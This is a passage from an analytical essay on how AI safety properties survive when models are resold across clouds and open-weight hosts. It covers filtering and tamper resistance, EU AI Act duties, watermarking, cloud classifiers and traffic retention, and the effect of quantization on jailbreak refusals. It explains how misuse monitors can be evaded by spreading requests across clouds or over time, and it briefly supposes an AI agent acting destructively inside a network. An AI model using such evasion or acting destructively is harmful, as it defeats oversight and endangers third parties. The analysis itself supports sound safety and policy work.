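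Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep out precise facts, which appear in only a few documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity or willingness to comply can arise without such facts. If so, filtering can't make honesty or refusal itself durable. Hacking is also hard to filter out, because much of it is ordinary programming skill that a developer probably couldn't leave out without ruining the model as a coding assistant.

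When filtering works, safety doesn't depend on identifying who is asking, because the model can't explain to anyone how to make a virus spread more easily. But it can't explain this to vaccine researchers either, so filtering has the same drawback as a blanket refusal.

### Newer tests of the same models

Work from October 2026 casts doubt on how much the filter achieved. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, took O'Brien's strictest filtered model and the unfiltered one, and first rewrote some of the weights in a mathematically equivalent form. This left the model's answers unchanged but altered how quickly it learned from further training. After 293 steps on questions from WMDP-Bio, the models scored as follows:

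| | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered model, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered model, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The team could also rewrite the unfiltered model so that it learned more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous documents. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering once they account for this trick.

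The table supports a weaker claim. On the questions used in training, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models disappeared. On the held-back questions, which are a better test of whether a model has learned the subject, it shrank from about 15 points to 6. With only three runs of each attack, the remaining 6 points could be partly noise. Results from 293 steps also give little evidence about what happens by step 10,000, where O'Brien's result was most impressive.

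Rosati and colleagues also prove, independently of these runs, that the amount of information left in a model can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. They construct a simple model that retains none of the removed information yet recovers it in a single step. D therefore can't prove that a model is tamper-resistant by showing that the information is gone. D has to attack the model and report how long the model resisted.

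Hardly any developer of leading open models reports testing them with hostile fine-tuning before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one such model with reported tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) describes these tests as necessary. It recommends that developers assess the whole range of versions other people might make from the weights, and reports that current safeguards typically fail in at least some of them.

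If one unguarded channel would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and no safeguard in the weights reliably survives a determined attacker, the developer's only dependable option is not to publish the weights.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Closed models raise a different difficulty, because the same model can be released with different safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which any business can buy, including through the three big clouds, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is for approved partners. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* says they are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way, and says that Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

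Anthropic therefore judged the combination of weights, classifiers and stored traffic fit for general sale, not the weights alone. A safety test of Fable applies to what a customer gets only if the version sold on that cloud also includes the classifiers and stored traffic, regardless of who operates the classifiers. Someone who stole only Fable's weights would probably have something close to Mythos.

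The AI Act handles this combination badly. Suppose D sells a model in the same two versions and A switches off the classifiers on the public one. A hasn't changed any weights or used any computing power for training, so it almost certainly hasn't modified the model under the Commission's test. A has broken its contract with D and now sells to everyone what D wanted to sell only to approved partners. But as long as the endpoint counts as a model rather than a system, Articles 53 to 55 still require nothing of A.

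Under its own terms, Anthropic evidently treats the classifiers as essential and the stored traffic as negotiable. It relies on stored traffic to spot misuse that no single request reveals, but it temporarily lets eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. It plans to move them to a service that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Some products built on Claude may also offer zero retention to their own business customers. The classifiers and the usage policy still apply to all traffic.

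*Deep Ignorance* sketches the opposite design, in which a developer could filter dangerous knowledge out of the weights and let trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. Every cloud would then host the safe version, which would limit the harm a careless seller or a thief could cause. For biology, this looks like the better design for a model with many sellers, provided filtering still works on much larger models. It would help less with cybersecurity if hacking is mostly general programming skill.

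### Marks on AI-generated content

The AI Act explicitly makes the provider of the AI system responsible for one property, the marking of AI-generated content. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make sure that people can detect it as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the article doesn't explicitly cover general-purpose models, and only encourage their developers to add marks.

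Systems already on the market when the duty took effect on 2 August 2026 had a grace period to add the marks, which ended on 2 December. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the model rules. The Commission approved the text of the guidelines in July but delayed formal adoption until the translations were ready, as its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains. By 5 November, its web page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described the guidelines as adopted and listed 23 languages.

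A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one for general-purpose models, sets out how to comply. According to a summary of the final version by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), most content needs two marks: signed metadata, which is a tamper-evident label attached to the file, and a watermark that people can't perceive. Plain text has nowhere to attach metadata, so text of 200 tokens or more, about 150 English words, needs only a watermark. Providers must normally offer a free way to check for their marks, though for text they may limit it to verified experts such as journalists and researchers.

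A text watermark usually nudges the model's choice between similar words, following a secret pattern that a detector can find. The inference software does this, so D's "model-level" watermark may not be in the weights. If it isn't, it will be missing on cloud A unless A's software applies it too.

### Where H gets its watermark

H's tool prints one sentence about each candidate, which is too short to need a watermark under the code. If H adds a feature that writes 250-word rejection letters, those are long enough to need one, and H is responsible for the watermark as the tool's provider.

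H could try to rely on D to mark the text. The guidelines let a system's provider use a mark applied by the model's developer or a third party if it meets the legal standard, but H must still be able to show that it does. In *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice*, published by Conventus Law, Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird reports that marking images is close to an industry convention. For text, one major developer had put a watermark in its consumer products, but by late July nobody had confirmed that the same mark appeared on text delivered through an API. The same model could therefore produce marked text in the developer's own chatbot and unmarked text in H's letters.

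H can't easily add the watermark afterwards either, because Belitz thinks the methods for marking finished text aren't yet good enough. H has to mark text only as far as is technically feasible, but that depends on the available technology and the system's design, so a small budget doesn't excuse H. Where no adequate mark exists, Belitz suggests that H keep a searchable record of the text it generates, offer a way to check text against that record, and document why it can't do more.

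Which company is responsible for the mark is less obvious for simpler products. Belitz counts an API that returns finished output as a finished system, and considers a company that puts a thin interface over it a deployer. If the Act is read as treating a plain endpoint as only a model, adding the interface creates the system, so the same company would be its provider. Some company is responsible for the mark on either reading, but A and its customer could each sincerely believe it's the other.

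Developers can promise more than the Act requires. According to the European Commission (2026), model developers may sign the code's section on marking even though the marking duty doesn't bind them as model developers. The Commission's list of signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Amazon. If H buys from a cloud that hasn't signed, it should ask in writing whether the developer's watermark is switched on there.

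IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, quotes a clause in the code under which signatories keep, where feasible, any metadata marks on content that users feed into their systems. This helps when someone edits a marked image with another company's tool, but the clause doesn't oblige a cloud to run D's watermarking software.

Having many sellers also makes checking harder, because a reader who suspects an AI wrote a letter doesn't know whose detector to try. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Freshfields describes four permitted methods, one of which is to put a signpost in the content that anyone can read and that identifies the right detector.

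A mark in the weights would be most useful for open models. An early draft of the code, summarised in Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), suggested encoding marks in open weights during training so that companies building on them could comply more easily. Host C would receive such a mark with the files, whether or not it cooperated. But C could retrain the model, and there is little reason to expect a watermark to survive retraining better than a refusal does. The final guidelines apply Article 50 fully to open-source systems but exempt open-source models, which leaves the duty with whoever builds the product.

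### Six properties by layer

Article 50(1) requires providers to design any system that talks directly with people so that those people know it is AI. This probably doesn't cover H's ranking tool, because recruiters see results but don't converse with the system. It would cover a chatbot that interviewed applicants. D can train a model to say that it's an AI when someone asks, but H has to put the notice on the screen. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that calling the chatbot an "assistant" isn't enough, and neither is a line in the terms and conditions. An AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it acts. D couldn't train that information into the model, because each of H's customers is a different employer.

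Accuracy belongs even more clearly to the product. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two kinds of safety assessment. Engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather, while AI researchers test a model for dangers that don't depend on any one use, such as explaining how to make bombs. A model can pass every test for such dangers and still rank nurses badly. Only H can test the ranking, and it has to do so on the endpoint it uses.

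Honesty is harder to classify. D trains a tendency toward honesty into the weights, but H's standing instructions can override it. If H tells the model to mention only encouraging reasons, the sentence it writes beside a rejected applicant's name will mislead the recruiter, even though D's training is intact.

| Property | Layer | Who controls it | Does it survive resale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of dangerous help | Weights, backed by classifiers | D trains it; whoever runs the endpoint runs the classifiers | Trained refusals do until someone retrains the model; filtered-out knowledge may stay out longer; classifiers survive only if the seller runs them |
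| Honesty | Weights, but standing instructions can undercut it | D, then H | The trained tendency does, unless someone retrains the model; H's instructions may override it |
| Content marking | The finished product by law; often the inference software in practice | H owes it; D or the seller may apply it | Only if the seller's software applies the mark or the mark is in the weights |
| Disclosure to users | The product's interface | H | No; H has to build it |
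| Accuracy in a given use | The whole product in its setting | H, with information from D and A; the employer controls its own data | Not reliably; H must test on the endpoint it uses |
| Logging | Servers and product | Whoever runs the endpoint; H for its own records | No; each operator has to set it up |

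## Filters, classifiers and monitoring on each cloud

A company that switches its chatbot from Llama to Claude inside Microsoft Foundry keeps the same login and billing, but it probably loses Microsoft's content filter and gets Anthropic's classifiers instead. Clouds differ in which requests they block, and even more in how much traffic they store and who searches it for misuse.

### What each cloud blocks

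Microsoft applies a default filter to many of the models Azure sells itself. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the filter looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates how severe each case is. In text, it blocks anything rated medium or higher. A stereotype about an ethnic group counts as low and gets through, while mocking or intimidating language aimed at the group counts as medium. For image models, Microsoft sets the threshold at low.

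This filter almost certainly doesn't cover Claude. Anthropic sells Claude through the Azure Marketplace, rather than Azure selling it directly. The filter also works only on requests sent through Microsoft's Model Inference API, but Anthropic has Foundry customers send requests to addresses in its own format. Microsoft's description is for the older version of the Foundry portal, so the details may have changed. Customers who want Microsoft's filter in front of Claude can set it up separately.

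Anthropic runs the service behind Claude's endpoint in Foundry and supplies its classifiers. They aren't an exact replacement for Microsoft's filter, because none of its four categories covers hacking, while the extra classifiers on Claude Fable concentrate on cybersecurity and biology. A general filter like Microsoft's could miss a request for help breaking into a hospital's network, since the request may contain no hatred, sex or violence.

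On Bedrock, Fable's classifiers run on servers that Anthropic can't reach. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes two points at which the classifiers can stop a request. The customer pays nothing if they block it before the model starts, but pays for any text already generated if they interrupt an answer.

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, another model could still answer a blocked request. AWS said that harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health would go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, at Opus prices. Foundry doesn't offer this automatic fallback, so customers there have to program their own. The fallback could make H's hiring tool unfair. If a classifier wrongly flagged the CV of an applicant who tests bank networks for weaknesses, Opus would assess that applicant and Fable would assess the other 399. H might not notice unless it checked which model produced each answer.

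AWS's own blocking is much narrower. In April 2026, AWS committed to blocking uploaded images that appeared to show child sexual abuse. It could also run classifiers for other harmful content, such as incitement to violence, but it used them to find repeated violations and email the customer. By November, AWS had extended the check to model-generated images, but it now said only that it "may" block such material.

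Google also presents its classifiers mainly as a way to detect abuse. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may store a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if a classifier finds suspicious activity. Its staff may then read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this storage by default. For partner models such as Claude and for open models, Google Cloud normally leaves prompt logging off, except for the most capable models.

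### Who can weaken a filter

A Foundry customer can use a toggle to switch off the four-category filter for any of its endpoints. Microsoft is stricter about the OpenAI models it runs, whose defaults also cover copyrighted material and prompt injection (hidden instructions, such as white text on a CV). Customers can adjust these settings, but only those Microsoft classes as managed customers may apply for full control, and it isn't accepting new managed customers.

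Customers have no comparable switch for Fable's classifiers, which Anthropic applies even under zero data retention. Organisations that need the abilities these classifiers block have to apply for Mythos instead.

It makes sense to treat the two kinds of filter differently. A publisher of crime novels has good reason to turn down a violence filter, and mostly its own staff and readers see the result. Turning off a cyberattack filter could harm people who have no dealings with the customer, so the customer shouldn't make that decision alone.

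### Misuse that no single request reveals

Suppose an attacker wants to steal an insurer's customer database. On Monday the attacker asks a model for a script that lists every machine on a network. On Wednesday the attacker asks for a program that checks whether employees have chosen weak passwords, and a week later for code that compresses a large folder and uploads it in small pieces. System administrators ask for all of these too. A classifier that checks each request separately has no good basis for blocking any of them, and only someone who can read the requests together can see the plan.

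Stolen passwords and access keys create a similar problem. An accounting firm's key might be used for months to process invoices during office hours, and then someone uses it at three in the morning to get help with network scans. A monitor can't detect the change without a record of normal use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse that involved stolen business credentials and argues that such cases are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. It adds that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts.

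Using several clouds makes misuse much easier to hide. Suppose each cloud has a monitor that raises an alarm after ten suspicious requests from one customer within 30 days. An attacker who sends 24 requests through one cloud in a month sets off the alarm, but one who sends eight through each of three clouds does not. Spreading the 24 requests evenly over three months on one cloud also avoids the alarm, because any 30 days would contain only about eight. Real monitors are more sophisticated than a counter, but they still can't use records from other clouds unless they have access to them.

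If the attacker used Fable on all three clouds, AWS would hold the Bedrock traffic, Anthropic the Foundry traffic and Google the traffic on its own cloud. Google requires its Fable 5 customers to share their traffic with Anthropic, so Anthropic would see traffic from every cloud except Bedrock. Microsoft also gives Anthropic the contact details and usage volumes of customers who buy Claude through Foundry, but these help only if the attacker uses the same name on every cloud.

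AWS may be able to compare what a customer asks Claude with what the same customer asks GPT, which neither developer can do from its own traffic. But AWS can't see the customer's accounts at Microsoft or Google.

### From no storage to shared storage

Until June 2026, Bedrock did not let model developers see individual conversations. In April, AWS still promised that its abuse detection was fully automated, that no person read customers' prompts or answers, and that Bedrock neither stored them nor passed them to developers. At most, a developer might receive anonymised statistics from AWS's classifiers. An earlier version of Anthropic's terms likewise stated that the company's technology on Bedrock and Google's cloud gave it no access to customers' content.

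The first change came on 1 June, when AWS revised its service terms to let abuse detection store prompts and answers for up to 30 days, ConductAtlas found. Eight days later, AWS launched Claude Fable 5, which explained at least some of the storage. To use the model, customers first had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which let AWS pass their traffic to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep it for 30 days, and its staff could review it. AWS warned customers that their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

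Anthropic wanted the traffic so that it could monitor across requests, and it planned to apply the same rule to future models of similar or greater ability. The Covered Models section of Anthropic's service terms now lets it store and review those models' traffic, including traffic from Bedrock and Google's cloud. The section overrides any earlier promise of zero retention from Anthropic. Older models on Bedrock kept their previous terms.

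### Customers object

The most forceful critic was Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at the firm Securosis. He wrote for the firm that companies had paid for Bedrock because it was a neutral party between them and the model developers, and that the new rule made it "a passthrough". Without the guarantee that developers wouldn't see their data, he argued, customers might as well buy directly from Anthropic, which offered more features.

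Some objections concerned legal duties. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that regulated customers would have to add Anthropic to their lists of subcontractors, amend their data-processing agreements and reconsider their legal basis for each use. American healthcare companies need a special contract with anyone who handles patients' data for them. Many had one with AWS, but it was unclear whether they now needed another with Anthropic. A German Reddit user called the change a deal breaker. One comment is weak evidence about the market, but any company with similar duties would face the same contract problems.

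Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. This objection is weaker than the others because AWS is also an American company, so the law already covered the data. Sharing the traffic only gave the authorities a second company to ask.

His complaint about the launch is harder to answer. AWS released the setting with the model and gave customers' security teams no advance notice. A company could block data sharing across all its accounts, but AWS had put the instructions in a subsection of its documentation and hadn't announced them. AWS also logged changes to the setting under a new label, so a company's existing alarms could miss an employee who switched sharing on.

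Microsoft, which itself resells Claude, limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention rule, according to a Reuters report on 10 June that cited The Verge. The concern was customer data and confidential information. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) described the episode as a sign of how quickly a safety rule can become an internal governance problem for companies.

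Anthropic published endorsements of the rule from the security chiefs of the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe. Anthropic presumably chose these endorsements because they were favourable, but both companies handle sensitive business data and have a lot to lose from a leak. The dispute soon had no practical effect on most customers, because AWS withdrew the model on 12 June for unrelated reasons.

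### AWS takes over the review

AWS has stored and reviewed the traffic itself since Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September. It introduced this arrangement in its launch post as a new setting, "aws_review". AWS also dropped the consent clause from its service terms that day. ConductAtlas found that it removed the sentence under which customers instructed AWS to send their content to Anthropic at the same time.

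The old setting still exists but no longer has any effect. By late November, after the release of Fable 5.2, AWS was describing it as a legacy option and saying that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today". Customers who had switched it on in June didn't need to change anything.

Customers can choose the new setting for a single project, and it doesn't cause AWS to store traffic for models that don't require storage, such as Opus 4.8. If a customer has chosen zero retention and calls Fable, Bedrock rejects the request and stores nothing.

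AWS states in its data-retention documentation that staff may review any request to a model with this requirement, but its abuse-detection documentation describes human review of traffic that a classifier has flagged. AWS probably reads mainly flagged traffic, but customers can't count on the rest staying unread.

AWS applies a looser rule to traffic to OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock. It keeps this traffic for up to 30 days only if a classifier has flagged it, and uses automated systems to search it for abuse. Keeping only flagged traffic protects confidentiality much better than the Fable rule does. Suppose a bank sends a million legitimate requests in a month and a classifier mistakenly flags one in a thousand. AWS would keep 1,000 of them under the OpenAI rule and all one million under the Fable rule. But the OpenAI rule depends on classifiers that an attacker may be trying to avoid.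 If an attacker sends 150 innocent-looking requests and the classifier flags one in fifty, AWS would keep only three, which may not be enough to reconstruct the attacker's plan.

### One policy on three clouds

Anthropic doesn't monitor Fable on Bedrock, although it says its Covered Models policies "follow the model". Its terms allow it to keep and review Bedrock traffic but don't oblige it to, and AWS doesn't send it any. The two companies' statements are compatible if the policies are read as requiring someone to store and check the traffic, without specifying who.

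Anthropic requires storage for at least 30 days, while AWS promises to keep the data for up to 30. Read literally, both can be true only if AWS deletes everything on the thirtieth day. AWS's use of the word "today" matters more, because customers have already agreed in Anthropic's terms that Anthropic may hold their Covered Model data. AWS could therefore restore the June arrangement with few contract changes, though it would presumably need to ask customers for permission again.

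Google's version is closer to the June rule. Google designates some models from other companies as "Advanced AI" and logs everything customers send to and receive from them. The list includes all versions of Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Newer Opus and Sonnet models count only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, so Google may log all traffic to a model in one project and none in another. Both Google and the developers run automated tools over the logs, and Google's staff may read flagged prompts.

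This is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, which leaves data handling to Google. Google governs the storage, but it tells customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Anthropic requires them to share the data. Google states no separate sharing requirement for Fable 5.1 or 5.2.

In Foundry, every request to Fable already goes to Anthropic's infrastructure, so whether content is shared with Anthropic is hardly in question. For Claude models running on Azure, InfoQ interpreted Microsoft's documentation in July to mean that flagged content could leave Azure for review by Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's documentation from late November, that content stays on Azure.

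| Model and cloud | Traffic stored by default | Who searches or reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems |
| Claude Fable in Foundry | All, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable on Google's platform | All, for up to 30 days | Google and Anthropic |
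| GPT Astra on Google's platform | All, for up to 30 days | Google and OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | Nobody |

Monitoring doesn't depend only on a model's developer. Google stores all traffic for OpenAI's Astra models, while AWS stores only what a classifier has flagged, so an attacker who read the documentation would choose AWS's Bedrock. Either the two clouds have different policies or OpenAI agreed different terms with each.

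### Keeping the data in the customer's cloud

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to design monitoring that doesn't require customers to hand over their conversations. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it encrypted with keys they control. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

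Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards two weeks later. Customers store their traffic in their own accounts at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. If the systems find something, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees don't have to read the traffic. As The Stack noted, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

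More than 100 companies, including large American banks, helped with the design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes part of a statement by Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo. He praised the division of labour, in which the bank keeps the data and the keys and Anthropic operates the detection. Even Stripe, whose security chief had endorsed the June rule on storing traffic, saw a benefit in keeping its logs in its own AWS account, which it said the new system would allow.

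This design works well when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a bank's credentials, or an AI agent starts behaving destructively inside its network, the bank wants to know and has the staff to respond. The design works less well when the customer is the attacker, because a front company set up to run cyberattacks would receive a warning that its attacks had been noticed. Anthropic reduces this danger by restricting the programme to customers it considers eligible, and its real-time classifiers keep running. But a respectable company can still have a dishonest employee on the team that receives the alerts.

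Keeping data in each company's own storage also makes it harder to compare activity across customers. Anthropic justified the original 30-day rule partly by the need to connect activity across accounts. If an attacker uses stolen keys from five companies, each company's storage holds only part of the evidence. Anthropic's systems could in principle compare alerts from all five, but Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether they do.

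Eligible Bedrock customers can use the temporary zero-retention option until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to store all their traffic for up to 30 days. In October, AWS still told customers that Anthropic decided who could have zero retention for Claude. By late November, AWS had tied eligibility to the new programme and was referring customers to its own account teams.

If anyone is exempt from storage in the meantime, banks with strong security are a sensible choice, although theirs are also the credentials an attacker would most like to steal.

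H sells its tool to employers, so it would probably need separate terms with Anthropic to use the option.

### Detection against confidentiality

If H used Fable on Bedrock, AWS would store up to 30 days of CVs, including names, addresses and sometimes medical explanations for employment gaps. A CV that mentioned cyberattacks might trigger a classifier, and an AWS employee might then read all of it. H would have to account for this in its contracts with employers, and employers might have to mention it in their privacy notices.

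Location adds to the problem, because AWS stores the traffic wherever it processes the request. At launch, it offered Fable 5.1 on Bedrock through American and worldwide routing, so job applications to a French employer could be stored outside Europe. H could avoid all this by using a model that requires no storage. The results might be worse, but ranking CVs hardly needs a model that Anthropic considers dangerous enough to monitor.

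Anthropic has a good argument that some attacks can't be found one request at a time, but how much stored traffic helps in practice is less clear. Its announcement refers to "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, from fraud to cyberattacks, but doesn't give the number of cases that only stored traffic revealed or explain why the right period is 30 days rather than seven or ninety. Both questions matter because EU data protection law allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it. Anthropic could answer them without exposing anyone's conversations, for example by publishing how old the earliest relevant request was in each case it detected.

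The September arrangement on Bedrock is a better compromise than the June one for most customers. AWS already had their data in its systems, and keeping the review there means they don't have to trust another company with it. This restores only part of the neutrality Farris valued, since AWS now stores customers' traffic, and may read it, at a developer's demand. But a cloud that never looks at its traffic isn't neutral towards the people its customers might attack.

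### Reviewers the developer doesn't employ

Anthropic must reduce the systemic risks of its models under Article 55 of the AI Act, and it has chosen to rely partly on AWS's staff to do so. This is acceptable in principle, because the duty is to reduce the risk, and companies often pay outsiders to test products or audit accounts. AWS's reviewers may do some of the work better, because AWS can see a customer's other activity on its cloud, such as a login from an unusual country.

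Anthropic can delegate the reading, but it still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so it needs to know what the reviewers find. In April, AWS said it might share anonymised classifier statistics with developers, but by November its abuse-detection documentation no longer mentioned them. The private contract between the two companies may well require reports, but customers and outside researchers can't check whether it does.

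Developers also use examples of misuse to improve their classifiers. If someone finds a way around Fable's safeguards through Foundry, Anthropic can study the exact wording and train a classifier to recognise it. AWS can't pass on the customer's text if the same thing happens on Bedrock. Its reviewers might be able to describe the method in general terms, but a paraphrase is much less useful for training a classifier than many real examples.

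Anthropic could check AWS's reviewers without seeing any customer's data by opening its own Bedrock accounts, under names the reviewers wouldn't recognise, and simulating attacks with harmless stand-ins. Some attacks could be spread over three weeks and others over several accounts. Anthropic could then measure what share of them AWS caught and how quickly. Both companies would have to agree to this in advance, but confidentiality wouldn't be an obstacle because the test traffic would belong to Anthropic.

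Enterprise Frontier Safeguards relies on customers as reviewers, which is harder to defend as a way of meeting the duty. The announced design doesn't require a bank to tell Anthropic what it found, and a dishonest customer would have good reason not to. OpenAI's plan seems stronger on this point because OpenAI receives a signal too. If that signal showed only that an account had triggered the same serious warning five times in a week, OpenAI could suspend the account or ask for an explanation without reading any prompts.

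## Whether every reseller serves the same model

D's safety tests apply to the copies on other companies' servers only if those copies match the one D tested. Any company that runs a large model has a financial reason to run it more cheaply, and doing so could change how the model behaves. Similarly, a toy maker can test one toy car and sell ten thousand because they all come off the same production line, but if the factory switches to a cheaper paint, the test no longer shows that the cars are safe.

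### Three meanings of "the same model"

Saying that two endpoints serve the same model might mean that they use the same weights. It might also mean that they have the same distribution of answers, so that any given answer to a prompt is equally likely on both. (Models usually choose their words partly at random, so even one endpoint seldom gives the same long answer twice.) Or it might mean that they have the same safety behaviour, such as refusing the same share of dangerous requests.

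If two endpoints had exactly the same distribution for every prompt, their refusals would match too, because a refusal is also an answer. But identical weights guarantee neither identical answers nor identical refusals. Host C could make any of these changes to D's open-weight model:

| Change by host C | Same weights? | Same distribution of answers? | Same safety behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the weights at 8 bits | No | Nearly | Yes, in the few small models tested |
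| Stores the weights at 4 bits | No | No | Depends on the model and the method |
| Compresses the inference cache | Yes | No | Depends on the model and the degree |
| Uses different inference software | Yes | Often not | Rarely measured |
| Adds hidden standing instructions | Yes | No | Not if they encourage harmful answers |
| Runs another model under the same name | No | No | Only by luck |

The inference cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, so that the software doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

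Any workable definition of "the same model" has to allow some variation in output. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) set several sellers' endpoints to always pick the most likely next token, which should remove the randomness. They sent 100 prompts and compared the answers with those from their own copies of two open models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because chips and inference software round numbers differently.

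### What compression does to refusals

Compressing the weights almost never makes host C a new provider, but it can change which requests the model refuses. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compressed three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each. At 8 bits, 65% to 93% of the replies differed from the original model's, but the share of harmful replies did not change significantly.

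Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious when it was compressed to 4 bits. Kaya sent both versions the same 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get around a model's refusals. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the compressed copy with 34.8%. The copy refused 54 prompts that the original had fulfilled and fulfilled 13 that the original had refused. If compression had only added noise, those 67 changes would have split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

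Rounding to 4 bits had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%. Random errors of the same size as the rounding errors had almost no effect on average, and another common 4-bit format had no effect on either model. Customers who know only that a host runs a model at 4 bits therefore can't tell whether the copy still refuses as the original does, and someone has to compare that particular copy with the original to find out.

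Ordinary quality checks are a poor substitute for safety tests, because a host that checks only quality can end up selling a compressed model that refuses far fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and compression level. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a version of Llama with a billion weights, the quality score rose by more than 8 points while refusals fell sharply.

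Compressing the KV cache can also weaken refusals, even though it doesn't change the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that, on 320 harmful requests, a 3-bit cache lowered DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate from 51.9% to 32.8%, hardly changed Gemma-2-9B's, and raised Llama-3.1-8B's. A 2-bit cache lowered Gemma's from 72.8% to 13.4%. The overall rate can also stay about the same while many individual responses change. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B refused almost as often as before, but it answered a fifth of the requests it had previously refused.

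H is worried about bias instead. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports how three models did on a test where many questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is "unknown". At 3 bits, the models gave stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the questions they had answered without bias at full precision. Ranking CVs is a different task, but H has good reason to ask how many bits its seller uses.

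Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the best ones on the big clouds, and larger models may tolerate compression better. Noise is also easy to mistake for an effect. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), between 6.7% and 12.0% of harmful prompts drew very inconsistent responses when only the random seed and the temperature (a setting for how random the word choice is) changed. A single refusal that turns into an answer may be chance, so an auditor has to count changes across hundreds of prompts.

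### How an outsider tests an endpoint

A customer can't see host C's weights but can compare its answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. Suppose an auditor asks each one ten times whether a two-year career gap should count against a job applicant, and allows only "yes" or "no". The trusted copy returns "no" eight times, and host C's endpoint returns "no" twice.

Ten answers make 45 pairs. In the trusted sample, 29 of those pairs match, and so do 29 in host C's sample. Between the two samples there are 100 pairs, of which only 32 match. The test statistic adds the two rates of agreement within the samples and subtracts twice the rate between them:

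29/45 + 29/45 − 2 × 32/100 ≈ 0.65

If both samples came from the same distribution, answers would agree about as often between the samples as within them, and the result would usually be close to zero. To check whether 0.65 could be due to chance, the auditor pools all twenty answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates the result each time. About 2.3% of the splits give a result at least as large as 0.65, so the auditor can conclude at the usual 5% level that the endpoints differ. If the trusted copy had returned "no" six times and host C four times, about two-thirds of the splits would have given a result at least as large as the observed one, and the auditor would have learned almost nothing.

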